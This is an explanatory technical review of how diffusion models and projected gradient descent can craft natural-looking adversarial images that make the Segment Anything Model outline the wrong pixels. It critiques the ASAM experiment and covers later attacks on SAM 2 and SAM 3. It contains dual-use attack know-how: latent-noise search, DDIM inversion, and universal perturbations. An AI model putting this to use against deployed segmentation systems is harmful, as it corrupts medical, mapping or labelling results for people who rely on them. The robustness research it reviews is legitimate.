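# Natural-looking adversarial images made with diffusion models against the Segment Anything Model

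## Segmentation by prompt, adversarial images and diffusion models

Image segmentation identifies which pixels of an image belong to an object. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in April 2023, performs promptable segmentation. A user gives SAM a prompt, such as a click on a dog or a box around it, and SAM returns a mask, the set of pixels it assigns to the dog. SAM and its successors are now used in medical imaging, remote sensing, video editing and the labelling of training data.

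An adversarial image is a picture altered or generated to make a model give a wrong output. Researchers have mostly made these images by adding faint, carefully computed noise to a photograph. Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, can instead redraw the photograph slightly, so that it still looks ordinary to people but SAM outlines the wrong region. How well this can work depends on how SAM produces a mask from a picture and how a diffusion model produces a picture from noise.

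### From picture to mask

*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAM, which consists of an image encoder, a prompt encoder and a mask decoder. The image encoder is a large vision transformer that does nearly all the computation. It takes an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, without the prompt, and produces an embedding, a grid of 64 by 64 positions with 256 numbers at each. Each position corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, though its numbers also depend on the rest of the image.

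SAM's prompt encoder is tiny compared with its image encoder. It turns a point into a vector of 256 numbers by adding a code for the point's location to a learned code for "foreground" or "background". A box becomes two such vectors, one each for its top-left and bottom-right corners. Users can also supply a rough mask, which SAM converts into a grid and adds to the image embedding. Text prompts appear in the 2023 paper only as an early experiment.

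The mask decoder is a two-layer transformer in which the prompt vectors and the image grid exchange information. The decoder then enlarges the grid fourfold and computes a score for each location. The mask consists of the locations that score above zero. A single click is often ambiguous, since a point on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it. SAM therefore returns three masks for one click, typically a whole, a part and a subpart, and ranks them by its estimate of their quality.

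Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, write the whole thing in one line:

$$M = \psi(\phi(I), \varphi(P))$$

where $\phi$ is the image encoder, $\varphi$ the prompt encoder and $\psi$ the decoder. The image $I$ enters only through $\phi(I)$, so SAM can compute that term once, store it, and reuse it for every prompt $P$ that follows. The decoder needs less than 1% of the encoder's computation, and a new click takes about 50 milliseconds in a web browser.

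Because all prompts on a picture share the embedding $\phi(I)$, an alteration that corrupts it can affect every prompt, which is why some attacks on SAM target only the encoder. An attack that works for one prompt may still fail for others, since an alteration tuned to one click may leave enough of the embedding intact for another. SAM's masks also have no class labels, so an attack can't make SAM call a cat a dog, as it could with a classifier. It has to move pixels into or out of the mask.

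Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024), in *SAM 2*, extended SAM to video by adding a memory of earlier frames and prompts, and an output that estimates whether the object is visible in the current frame. On a single photograph the memory is empty and SAM 2 behaves much like SAM, but a different encoder makes it six times faster and somewhat more accurate. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, let the user type a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", or box one example, and the model returns a mask for every matching object. The model first estimates the probability that the concept occurs anywhere in the picture, called the presence score, then multiplies each candidate's own score by it. If a candidate scores 0.9 and the presence score is 0.3, the result is 0.27. This is below the threshold of 0.5 that Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) used in their experiments in *Universal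 Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, so the object is left out of the output. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) describes cases without an attacker in which part of the model responds to a concept but a low presence score blocks every detection.

### Scoring a mask

The usual measure of a mask's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the number in at least one of them. If the true mask has 10,000 pixels and SAM predicts 9,500, of which 9,000 are correct, the union is 10,000 + 9,500 − 9,000 = 10,500 pixels and the IoU is 9,000/10,500, or 0.86. If SAM predicts 8,000 pixels after an attack and only 2,000 lie on the object, the union is 16,000 and the IoU falls to 2,000/16,000, or 0.125. The mask is nearly as big as before, but most of it is outside the object. The mIoU is the mean IoU over many masks.

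The same attack can look stronger or weaker depending on how a study computes this number. By default, Mintun and colleagues score the mask that SAM ranks first, while Huang and colleagues score the returned mask that fits best. The second method favors SAM, because an attack has to spoil all three masks before the score drops. Averaging in the background, as is common in segmentation research, favors SAM even more. If the picture in the example had a million pixels, the background's IoU after the attack would be about 0.99, and the average of object and background would be 0.56, which would make the attack look harmless.

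IoU also depends on the reference masks. Without any attack, Huang and colleagues measured an mIoU of 0.954 on pictures from SA-1B, the dataset on which Meta trained SAM, but only 0.782 on KITTI, a set of driving scenes. SAM itself drew the masks in SA-1B, so the higher score partly reflects SAM's consistency with its own output. SAM can also make large errors on unfamiliar material without being attacked. Qamar (2026) reports in *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images* that SAM does well on high-contrast objects with clear boundaries but struggles with small lesions and low-contrast structures. A low IoU on an attacked picture is therefore hard to interpret without the IoU on the original.

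### Adversarial images with and without a cap

The classic recipe for an adversarial image puts a cap on the change. In a norm-bounded perturbation with a cap of 8/255, no colour value may move by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 has to end up between 112 and 128. Within that limit the attacker looks for the most damaging change, and the standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update rule, here with the gradient's current point written out:

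$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The loss $L$ measures how far the output of a model with weights $\theta$ is from the right answer $y$. Its gradient shows, for each colour value in the current picture $x^t$, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ around the original $x$ back to the edge of that set. Taking a single step of the full permitted size gives the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses gradients will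 rarely do much better than PGD.

To attack SAM with PGD, the attacker fixes a prompt, takes the true mask as $y$, and backpropagates the gradient through the decoder and the encoder to the pixels. Huang and colleagues did this with one click per picture, ten steps of 1/255 and caps of up to 8/255. On SA-1B their attacks cut the mIoU by as much as 0.352, to about 0.60. At the largest cap, PGD lowered mean pixel accuracy from 0.976 to roughly 0.68, while the single step of FGSM lowered it only to 0.897. Distortions not designed to fool SAM did far less harm. Even at the highest severity, most kinds of noise, weather and digital distortion reduced SAM's mIoU by less than 12%, and blur had the largest effect.

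Researchers cap the change to an image mostly because this keeps the right answer fixed. If no pixel has changed visibly, the dog is still a dog and its outline is where it was, so nobody has to check. The cap is less convincing as a description of real attackers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports that a search found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attacker would strictly need an indistinguishable change. Being inconspicuous often helps an attacker, but an image can be inconspicuous without being nearly identical to an original.

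Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, turned this into a definition. Let $O$ be the pictures that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the answer a person would give, and $f(x)$ the model's answer. The unrestricted adversarial images are then

$$A_u = \{x \in O \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

Norm-bounded adversarial images are a subset of unrestricted ones because they must also lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of some picture that the model gets right. In their example, an attacker limited to perturbations puts stickers on an existing stop sign, but an unrestricted attacker can manufacture a new one with a different font or size, provided that drivers still read it as a stop sign.

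Defences that assume a cap on the size of the perturbation do not cover attacks without one. In the same study, the team attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to be fooled on no more than 5.8% of images by perturbations of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the unrestricted images the team generated against it, 88.8% fooled the classifier while people still recognised the intended digit. The guarantee still held, because it applied only to perturbations within that limit.

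With unrestricted adversarial images, somebody has to establish the right answer. Song and colleagues showed every image to five crowd workers and took a majority vote. This is harder for segmentation, because the right answer is a whole outline. If a generator moves a dog's ear while redrawing the photograph, the old mask no longer fits, and part of the measured drop in IoU comes from scoring a correct prediction against that mask. The difficulty dates back at least to *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), which used a pre-diffusion generator for what it describes as the first unrestricted attack on semantic segmentation. It applies equally to natural adversarial images, the unrestricted images that an attacker means to pass off as ordinary photographs.

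### How a diffusion model redraws a photograph

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. During training, a program takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$. In the notation of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, the mixture at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. At $\alpha_t = 0.25$, for instance, the image enters with weight 0.5 and the noise with weight 0.87. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ sees the mixture and has to predict the noise in it. Once it can do that, anyone can solve the equation for $x_0$ and get an estimate of the clean image:

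$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

From heavy noise this estimate is poor, so the sampler doesn't jump straight to it. It mixes the estimate with slightly less noise than before and asks the network again:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

"Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models" introduced a sampler, known as DDIM, that doesn't add fresh random noise at every step as earlier samplers did, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture. For attackers, the useful part is this fixed relation between starting noise and finished picture. DDIM also needs far fewer steps, which made it 10 to 50 times faster in the paper's tests.

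Stable Diffusion runs diffusion on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. An encoder shrinks the image, typically from 512 by 512 pixels to a 64 by 64 grid, as *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) describes. The denoising runs on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) explains that this avoids the large amount of computation that diffusion on raw pixels uses for details nobody can see.

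The compression loses information. *SDXL* (2023) reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 23.4 decibels for the Stable Diffusion 1.x encoder and decoder alone, without diffusion, on images of 256 by 256 pixels. This is a typical error of about 17 on a scale of 255, about twice the common cap of 8. A photograph that has only passed through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder has therefore probably exceeded the norm bound before any attack. It still looks like the same photograph, which shows how poorly pixel distance tracks what people notice. A fair experiment therefore needs a control in which the same photograph passes through the same generator with no attack.

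Text steers the process through guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the description $c$ and once with an empty text $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference by a weight $w$:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right)$$

When $w=1$, this equals the prediction for the description. Higher values make the image follow the text more closely, and 7.5 is a common choice.

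To alter an existing photograph, the attacker needs a starting noise that leads back to it. Adding random noise won't do, because denoising then produces a similar picture at best. *DIA* (2025) names SDEdit, one of the first methods for editing images with diffusion, as working in this random way. DDIM inversion runs the deterministic sampler in the other direction instead, as in the formula that *MDP* (2023) gives:

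$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t+1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$$

Repeating this step from the clean photograph through increasing noise levels produces a noise pattern from which the ordinary sampler can approximately regenerate the photograph. An exact reversal would need the network's prediction at $x_{t+1}$, which isn't available yet, so the formula uses the prediction at $x_t$ instead. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that this substitution is nearly correct only if the steps are very small.

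*Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that a high guidance weight $w$ amplifies the errors until the regenerated picture drifts away from the original. Null-text inversion is a common fix, and *Improving Tuning-Free Real Image Editing with Proximal Guidance* (2023) describes it step by step. The method inverts the photograph with $w=1$ and records every intermediate latent. Then it samples with the high $w$ and, at each step, adjusts the numbers that represent the empty text until the latent returns to the recorded path, without changing the network's weights.

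The attacker inverts a photograph, nudges the latent or the text embedding, regenerates the picture and feeds it to SAM. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) points out that the deterministic sampler is differentiable with respect to the text condition, and by the chain rule the same is true of the latent. The attacker can therefore backpropagate SAM's loss through the pixels and the denoising steps, and repeat the loop much as in PGD. One existing attack on SAM uses Stable Diffusion. The attacker hopes the generator will turn each nudge into a plausible change of texture, light or shape, where PGD would leave speckle. Generators trained on photographs tend to do this, but a large enough nudge will produce a picture that looks wrong to anyone.

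### What attackers know and what they want

An attack is white-box if the attacker has the target's weights and can compute its gradients. This is a realistic assumption for SAM, because Meta published the weights of all three generations. However, the attacker often doesn't know the prompt. Someone who posts an altered photograph cannot know where a stranger will click, so they have to find an alteration that works for many clicks at once or one that ruins the embedding. In their attack on SAM 3, Wang and colleagues go further and compute a single perturbation meant to work for every picture and every noun-phrase prompt.

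In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's weights, perhaps because a company has retrained SAM on its own data or runs another model behind a closed interface. The attacker can send test images to the model and observe the output, or build the adversarial image against a surrogate model and hope that it also fools the target.

Attackers also differ in the result they want. To get no mask at all, they push every score below zero. To get any wrong mask, they raise the loss against the true one. To get a chosen mask, say the lamp post when the user clicks on the pedestrian, they lower the loss against the lamp post's outline. This should be harder, because only one of the many wrong masks is the lamp post. The measure of success has to match the aim, since an IoU of 0.125 with the pedestrian is a success for an attacker who wants any error but is no evidence that SAM outlined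 the lamp post. With SAM 3, an attacker could also try to make an absent object appear, which Wang and colleagues mention but do not study.

Perturbations that make SAM return an empty mask can also be used to locate forgeries, though not to prevent them. *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* (Song, Luo and Wan, 2025) proposes that photographers add such a perturbation to their own pictures before publishing them. The perturbation drives SAM's scores towards one constant value everywhere, so that SAM finds nothing to outline. If a forger later pastes in or regenerates part of the picture, that part no longer carries the right perturbation and stands out in SAM's scores.

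The perturbation comes from PGD with steps of 2/255 and a cap of 16/255, twice the common limit. A plain attack left edges and textures that SAM could still detect, so the team added terms that concentrate the change on fine detail and protect the coarse structure that people notice. The setting is unusually easy for an attacker because the owner chooses both the checking model and its prompt, a single point in the top-left corner, so neither the weights nor the prompt has to be guessed.

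The method located altered pixels with F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.97 in pictures edited with five AI tools, including Stable Diffusion's inpainting. (F1 combines the share of flagged pixels that are altered with the share of altered pixels that are flagged.) EditGuard, an earlier protection scheme that hides information in the image, scored about the same. The method did much worse on six older collections of manipulated photographs, with IoU between 0.27 and 0.74, though it still mostly outperformed the alternatives. Randomly degrading the pictures lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.945. A forger who knows about the perturbation and tries to remove or imitate it would be harder to defend against than random degradation.

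## A direct experiment on SAM

In *ASAM*, Li, Xiao and Tang (2024) used Stable Diffusion to redraw about 10,000 photographs so that SAM would outline the objects in them wrongly. This appears to be the only published experiment that uses a diffusion model to attack SAM. They worked at the phone maker vivo, and their aim was to make SAM more accurate by training it on difficult images, because natural-looking adversarial text had already done this for language models. The paper therefore covers in detail how they made the images and how SAM improved after training on them, but contains very little on how badly the images fool SAM.

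### Making the images

BLIP-2, a captioning model, first describes the photograph. ASAM then runs 50 steps of DDIM inversion and ten rounds of null-text optimisation, so that Stable Diffusion 1.5 can regenerate the photograph from the noise $\bar{x}_T$, the caption's embedding and the empty-text embeddings.

An attacker could tamper with any of these ingredients. Li and colleagues change only the noise, which holds most of the picture's detail. They leave the text embeddings alone because the caption preserves the content and the empty-text embeddings preserve the quality. The search adapts an earlier diffusion attack on image classifiers, and looks for a change $\delta$ to the noise that solves

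$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{S}_\theta(\bar{x}_0),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\kappa$$

Here $\bar{x}_0$ is the image that the sampler produces from the altered noise, $\mathcal{S}_\theta$ is SAM with its weights frozen, and $y$ is the object's mask in SA-1B. Each value in the noise may change by at most $\kappa$. The formula has no term for the prompt, and Li and colleagues did not test whether an image made with one prompt also defeats SAM with another.

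The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of three common measures of mask error. Mean squared error and binary cross-entropy compare two masks pixel by pixel, so a small object in a large picture hardly affects them. Dice loss compares areas, and equals 1 minus the ratio of twice the shared area to the sum of the two masks' areas. If the true mask has 10,000 pixels and SAM's has 8,000, with 2,000 in common, the Dice loss is 1 − 4,000/18,000, or 0.78.

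To find $\delta$, the attacker has to know how the loss responds to each number in the starting noise. By the chain rule, this is a product with one factor for every denoising step:

$$\nabla_{\bar{x}_T}\mathcal{L}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \bar{x}_0}\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial \bar{x}_{t-1}}{\partial \bar{x}_t}$$

The main paper stops at this formula, but Li and colleagues didn't compute the product, which takes too much memory. *ControlNet++* (2024), a study of how to make image generators follow a given layout, estimates that storing the gradients takes about 6.8 gigabytes for one denoising step and 340 gigabytes for fifty. The graphics cards used for ASAM had 48 gigabytes each. Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them saves memory but makes an already slow procedure slower.

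Li, Xiao and Tang (2024), in *Supplementary Material for ASAM*, replace every factor after the first with a single constant. They take the equation that mixes a clean image with noise, solve it for the clean image, and differentiate as if the noise term were fixed:

$$\frac{\partial \bar{x}_0}{\partial \bar{x}_T}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_T}}\approx 14.58$$

In the real sampler, the network predicts the noise again at every step, and the prediction depends on the latent that the attacker is changing. The shortcut ignores this and treats the noise term as fixed. The value 14.58 hardly matters, because the attacker chooses the step size anyway. The shortcut therefore amounts to working out how the finished latent would have to change to raise SAM's loss, then making that change to the starting noise. This may work reasonably well, since the noise in one corner of the grid probably has most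 of its effect on the same corner of the picture. But it isn't guaranteed to raise the loss, and the only way to find out is to run SAM on the results.

The search takes ten steps with $\kappa = 0.02$ against the ViT-B version of SAM, the smallest of the three. The numbers in the starting noise have a typical size of 1, so each can change by up to about 2% of that. ASAM therefore does have a cap, but on changes to the noise rather than to the pixels.

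The real limit may not have been 0.02. The example command in the code released with *ASAM* (Li et al., 2024) sets a limit of 0.2 and a step size of 0.02, and it appears to select a different norm. The paper may have reported the step size as the limit, since ten steps of 0.02 add up to 0.2. If so, the noise could move ten times as far as the paper states. Anyone who repeats the experiment should try both values.

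### Keeping the outline in place

Once the noise has changed, the sampler no longer reproduces the original photograph exactly, and an object can come out slightly larger, smaller or displaced. Suppose a square of 100 by 100 pixels moves 10 pixels to the right, and SAM segments it perfectly in its new position. The new mask and the old one share 9,000 pixels, and their union has 11,000, so the IoU is 9,000/11,000, or 0.82. The score has fallen by 0.18 even though SAM has made no error. With a square of 20 by 20 pixels, the same shift gives 200/600, or 0.33, which most readers of a results table would take for a successful attack.

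The search makes this worse because it maximises the loss against the old mask. That loss rises if SAM segments the object wrongly, but it also rises if the object moves, which may well be easier to achieve when the optimiser can change shapes. For ASAM, the damage would carry over into training, since pairing a picture with a misaligned mask trains SAM to draw outlines in the wrong place.

Li and colleagues therefore add a ControlNet, an attachment that makes Stable Diffusion follow a spatial guide, in this case the object's mask. It contains a trainable copy of the denoising network's first 12 blocks and its middle block. At every denoising step, the copy receives the mask and the noisy latent, and its outputs go into the original network at the matching places. More precise captions couldn't replace the mask, because words can't describe an exact contour.

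The paper states that the generated images stay aligned with their masks, but does not measure this. Measurements from other projects suggest that a ControlNet greatly improves alignment but does not guarantee it. In "ControlNet++", an ordinary ControlNet generated pictures from segmentation masks, and a strong segmentation model, Mask2Former, then tried to recover the masks. It reached an mIoU of 32.55 on the generated pictures, against 50.7 on real photographs. That setting is harder than ASAM's, because the generator started from random noise and was guided only by the mask and a caption, whereas ASAM starts from noise that already encodes the photograph. Some of the gap may also arise because generated pictures differ from Mask2Former's training data. Still, the generator clearly did not follow the masks exactly. For example, it often added extra picture frames to walls.

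Yin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing*, worked under conditions much closer to ASAM's. They inverted real photographs, changed the color, material, pattern or style of what was in them, and reused the original masks to test segmentation models. They measured structural change as a distance between image features, where 0 means no change. When they edited an object's material, the distance was 0.052 with a standard editing method. Adding a ControlNet reduced it by about four fifths, to 0.010, and also confining the network's attention to the object's mask reduced it to 0.003. Even with both safeguards, the team checked the pictures and discarded those with noticeable errors.

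The same benchmark shows how much harmless edits can reduce segmentation accuracy. Yin and colleagues requested edits such as a wooden horse or a violet bus, without searching for ones that would fool a model. They tested several systems, including a version of SEEM that uses SAM's image encoder. Its mIoU fell from 89.1 on regenerated photographs to an average of 67.2 on the edits, a loss of 21.9 points, compared with 16.1 for SEEM with another encoder. It fell to 51.0 when objects were turned into paper and to 28.2 when photographs were turned into sketches. Some of this loss may come from misclassified objects, since SEEM has to name what it segments and SAM does not. The figures still provide a baseline for any diffusion attack. If SAM loses 20 points on adversarial images, the attacker still has to show that arbitrary edits of the same strength would have caused a smaller loss.

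Regenerating an image without editing it is much less of a problem. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on photographs that had been inverted and regenerated without edits. Average mIoU fell from 84.43 to 83.19 on one dataset and from 44.58 to 43.89 on another. Editing is riskier because methods that work without a mask tend to alter details just outside the object's edge, for example when they change its color. To prevent this, the team restored the original latent outside the object's mask at every denoising step, though artifacts could still appear along the edges.

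The 2026 benchmark handles doubtful edges automatically. It runs a segmentation model trained on real photographs on each edited picture and drops the label of any pixel where the model's loss is more than double, or less than half, the average for that class. This filter is sensible for ordinary edits but would be a mistake for adversarial ones. An attack succeeds where a segmentation model's loss is unusually high, so the filter would delete many of the successes along with the faulty labels. For adversarial images, there seems to be no good substitute for having people check the outlines or draw new ones without seeing SAM's output. Li and colleagues report no check of this kind.

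An object's outline can also stay in place but become hard to see. The ASAM supplement shows adversarial images in which the foreground and background have become more alike. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because it prepares SAM for camouflaged objects. But if the contrast drops far enough, people will also be unsure where the object ends, and SAM's error becomes understandable. A ControlNet does not prevent this, because it controls the edge's position but not its visibility.

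### The look of the images and their effect on SAM

Li and colleagues judged naturalness with four automatic scores that rate how good a picture looks without comparing it with the original. They scored the original photographs, the same photographs after inversion and regeneration, the ASAM images, and images from two rival methods, PGD and DAT (another adversarial training method). Higher is better in every column.

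| Images | TReS | NIMA | MUSIQ | HyperIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 78.46 | 5.18 | 4.07 | 0.72 |
| Regenerated, no attack | 78.59 | 5.19 | 4.11 | 0.72 |
| ASAM | 76.73 | 5.20 | 4.12 | 0.71 |
| PGD | 76.17 | 5.04 | 3.85 | 0.69 |
| DAT | 66.13 | 4.76 | 3.83 | 0.63 |

The ASAM images score better than the PGD images on all four measures and slightly better than the original photographs on two. But on TReS they are much closer to the PGD images than to the originals. The advantage over PGD is also hard to interpret, because Li and colleagues don't state the cap they used for the PGD noise. Noise capped at 2/255 is much fainter than noise capped at 16/255 and would presumably score better. Nobody asked people whether they could pick out the altered pictures, so the only evidence of stealth is these scores and a few printed examples.

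A bigger gap in the evidence is that neither the paper nor its supplement gives SAM's accuracy on the ASAM images. The regenerated photographs score almost the same as the ASAM images on three of the four measures, as one would expect if the search had changed very little. The ASAM images could therefore look natural because the attack does little. To rule this out, Li and colleagues would have needed SAM's mIoU on the original photographs, on the regenerated ones, on regenerated ones with random changes of the same size to the noise, and on the ASAM images. They must have been able to get most of these numbers easily, since the search runs SAM on every picture ten times.

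Without them, the experiment can't show how vulnerable SAM is to natural-looking images. It does show that the whole process, from photograph to noise to altered photograph, can be run against SAM on thousands of pictures with eight graphics cards. The best evidence that the search has any effect on the pictures is indirect, and comes from what happened when Li and colleagues trained SAM on them.

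### Training SAM on the images

Li and colleagues train only SAM's output tokens, a few learned vectors that the mask decoder takes in with the prompt and uses to produce masks. These tokens make up about 0.001% of SAM's parameters, or roughly a thousand numbers. They are trained for 10 epochs on pictures from the first file of SA-1B, which Li and colleagues describe as 1% of the dataset. However, the released code processes about 11,200 of SA-1B's 11 million pictures, which is closer to 0.1%.

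They then tested the tuned model, also called ASAM, on 14 datasets that SAM had not trained on, using boxes as prompts. The images included street scenes, parking lots, boulders, recycling waste, wildlife and cells under a microscope. Tuning raised SAM's mIoU on every dataset, by 1.3 points on average according to the paper, from about 76.2 to 77.6. The gain was largest on recycling waste, at 3.9 points. It was 2.3 points on camouflaged animals and only 0.2 on microscope images. A consistent improvement from such a small intervention is a respectable result, but boxes are the easiest prompts for SAM, and the main comparison has no scores for clicks.

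The supplement repeats the training with different numbers of adversarial pictures and with larger versions of SAM. On a subset of five datasets, 1,000 pictures raised the mean from 73.2 to 73.8, 10,000 raised it to 74.5, and 15,000 to 74.6. With 3,000 pictures the mean was 73.6, slightly lower than with 1,000, which suggests that chance can move these averages by a few tenths of a point. On the same five datasets, the gain was 1.3 points for ViT-B, 0.6 for ViT-L and 0.3 for ViT-H, the largest model. The ViT-H gain is hard to distinguish from chance without repeated runs.

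Li and colleagues also put their tuned tokens into two other models built on SAM. HQ-SAM, which produces finer edges, improved from 86.3 to 86.8 mIoU across four datasets. SAM-Adapter, which specialises SAM for difficult material, reduced its error rate in finding shadows from 5.44 to 4.58 and did better on two datasets of camouflaged animals.

In the section of the main paper titled "Framework Transferability", Li and colleagues repeated their procedure on EfficientSAM, a smaller and faster relative of SAM, and found gains of 0.3 to 1.3 points on five datasets. So the training recipe works on a second model. The title could mislead readers who know the term "transferability" from research on attacks, where it means that an image made to fool one model also fools another. Li and colleagues did not test whether the images made for SAM would also fool EfficientSAM.

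#### The comparison with PGD

Li and colleagues also trained SAM on images from three rival methods, and its average over the 14 datasets fell each time. It dropped from 76.2 to 55.1 with PGD images, to 49.4 with DAT images, and to 54.5 with images from DatasetDM, which generates new images together with their masks. At first glance, these results suggest that training on natural adversarial images helps SAM, while training on noisy ones badly harms it.

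Li and colleagues explain that SAM has already learned from an enormous dataset, so noisy copies of the same pictures add nothing new and further training may disturb what it has learned. This would explain why PGD images bring no gain, but it is less convincing as an explanation for a loss of 21 points. The objects in PGD images have not moved, so the masks are correct, and at ordinary caps the pictures look nearly the same as those SAM was originally trained on. A small amount of careful training on them shouldn't do that much damage.

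The training procedure is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues don't state which of SAM's parameters they trained on the PGD images, and their results on their own adversarial images show that this choice matters. Adjusting the output tokens raised the mean over five datasets from 73.2 to 74.5, but in the supplement, training the whole decoder lowered it to about 70, and training all of SAM lowered it to 67.5. If the PGD version went through full training and the ASAM version did not, the comparison was unfair. But full training on ASAM images lowered the mean by only about 6 points, so this can't fully explain the PGD result unless PGD images are especially harmful.

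The other reason comes from the ablation, in which Li and colleagues left out parts of their method and trained SAM on the images the remaining steps produced. Inversion and regeneration alone, without the attack or ControlNet, produce close copies of ordinary photographs. Training on these copies gave an average of 59.1, a loss of 17 points. This is only 4 points better than training on PGD images, so something in the procedure did great damage even without adversarial changes. Shifted outlines may be part of the cause, though they can't explain the PGD result. The learning rate may be another part, since it rose to 0.05, fifty times the usual default for the Adam optimiser they used.

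The obvious control would be to train the same tokens, at the same learning rate, on the original photographs with their original masks. Neither the paper nor the supplement includes it, though it would have been the easiest experiment in the project. If SAM's average also fell to 55 or 60, PGD noise would explain little of the drop, and ASAM images would somehow be counteracting a harmful training procedure. If the average stayed at 76, there would be much stronger evidence that PGD images cause the drop.

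The ablation also tested two partial versions, one that added only the search in the noise and one that added only the ControlNet. The better one reached 69.3 and the other 54.3, both well below SAM's untrained level. Only the full method, at 77.6, improved on that level. The search and the ControlNet therefore each added at least 8 points once the other was in place. This is good evidence that the search changes the pictures substantially, and that a ControlNet matters when people reuse the old masks. "ControlNet++" also supports the point about masks. Adding pictures from an ordinary ControlNet to real training photographs left a segmentation model's mIoU almost unchanged, at 34.11 against 34.08, while adding pictures that followed their masks more closely raised it by 1.76 points.

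The 8-point gain does not prove that the search fooled SAM. Training can also benefit from pictures that are merely more varied or lower in contrast, and the supplement shows that the search produced such pictures.

#### No attack on the tuned model

Li and colleagues did not test whether their tuned model, ASAM, resists attack, either with new diffusion images or with PGD. The name may suggest that it does, because adversarial training is usually meant to make a model harder to attack. The project page, vivo's *ASAM* (2024), lists only gains in ordinary accuracy. By contrast, *Robust SAM* (2025) tests its retrained model under attack.

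ASAM may offer little protection, because its image encoder has the same weights as SAM's and so produces exactly the same embedding for any altered image. An attack that corrupts the embedding does the same damage to it in both models, and ASAM's new output tokens can only help the decoder make better use of the information that remains. The new tokens might help a little, and an attack computed through the old tokens may transfer to them imperfectly. But an attacker can also download ASAM and repeat the search on it.

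### After ASAM

Attacks on SAM's successors have gone back to noise with a limit on pixel change. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) describes a single perturbation that targets SAM 2 across many videos and prompts. Wang and colleagues present one for SAM 3, as does *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026). In November 2026, *Distractors are the Real Enemy* presented an attack on video tracking with SAM 2 and compared it, under the same limit on pixel change, with eight earlier methods, none of which uses a diffusion model.

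One reason is probably the amount of computation required. An attacker can compute a universal perturbation once and add it to any number of pictures, but ASAM has to invert and optimise each photograph separately, and doing this for every frame of a video would take even longer. Capping pixel changes also avoids the problem with outlines.

The closest thing to a diffusion attack on SAM 2 comes from research on animal camouflage. *SeamCam* (Karimi Monsefi, Meyarian and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an animal blends into its surroundings. The detector Grounding DINO receives the species name and proposes up to seven boxes where the animal might be, and SAM 2 outlines whatever is in each box. A program then tries every combination of these outlines (at most 127 combinations) and keeps the one that best matches the true mask. The camouflage score is one minus the IoU of that match, so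 a score of 0.4 means that even the best combination reached an IoU of only 0.6.

The team used this score to train Stable Diffusion 2 to paint new backgrounds around a given animal. For each training photograph of a naturally camouflaged animal, the generator produced candidates from 12 habitat descriptions. The team then trained the generator to prefer the real photograph over the highest-scoring candidate, on the theory that a model learns most when the rejected picture is its best one. The mean camouflage score of the generated pictures rose from 0.18 to 0.38, so the best IoU that the detector and SAM 2 could jointly achieve fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

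This design avoids the problem of displaced outlines because it keeps the animal fixed and changes only the background. The old mask remains correct as long as the generator doesn't paint over the animal's edge or add to its body. An attacker who wanted to use diffusion against SAM 2 or SAM 3 could adapt this design to search for a background that harms segmentation, though this would change most of the picture.

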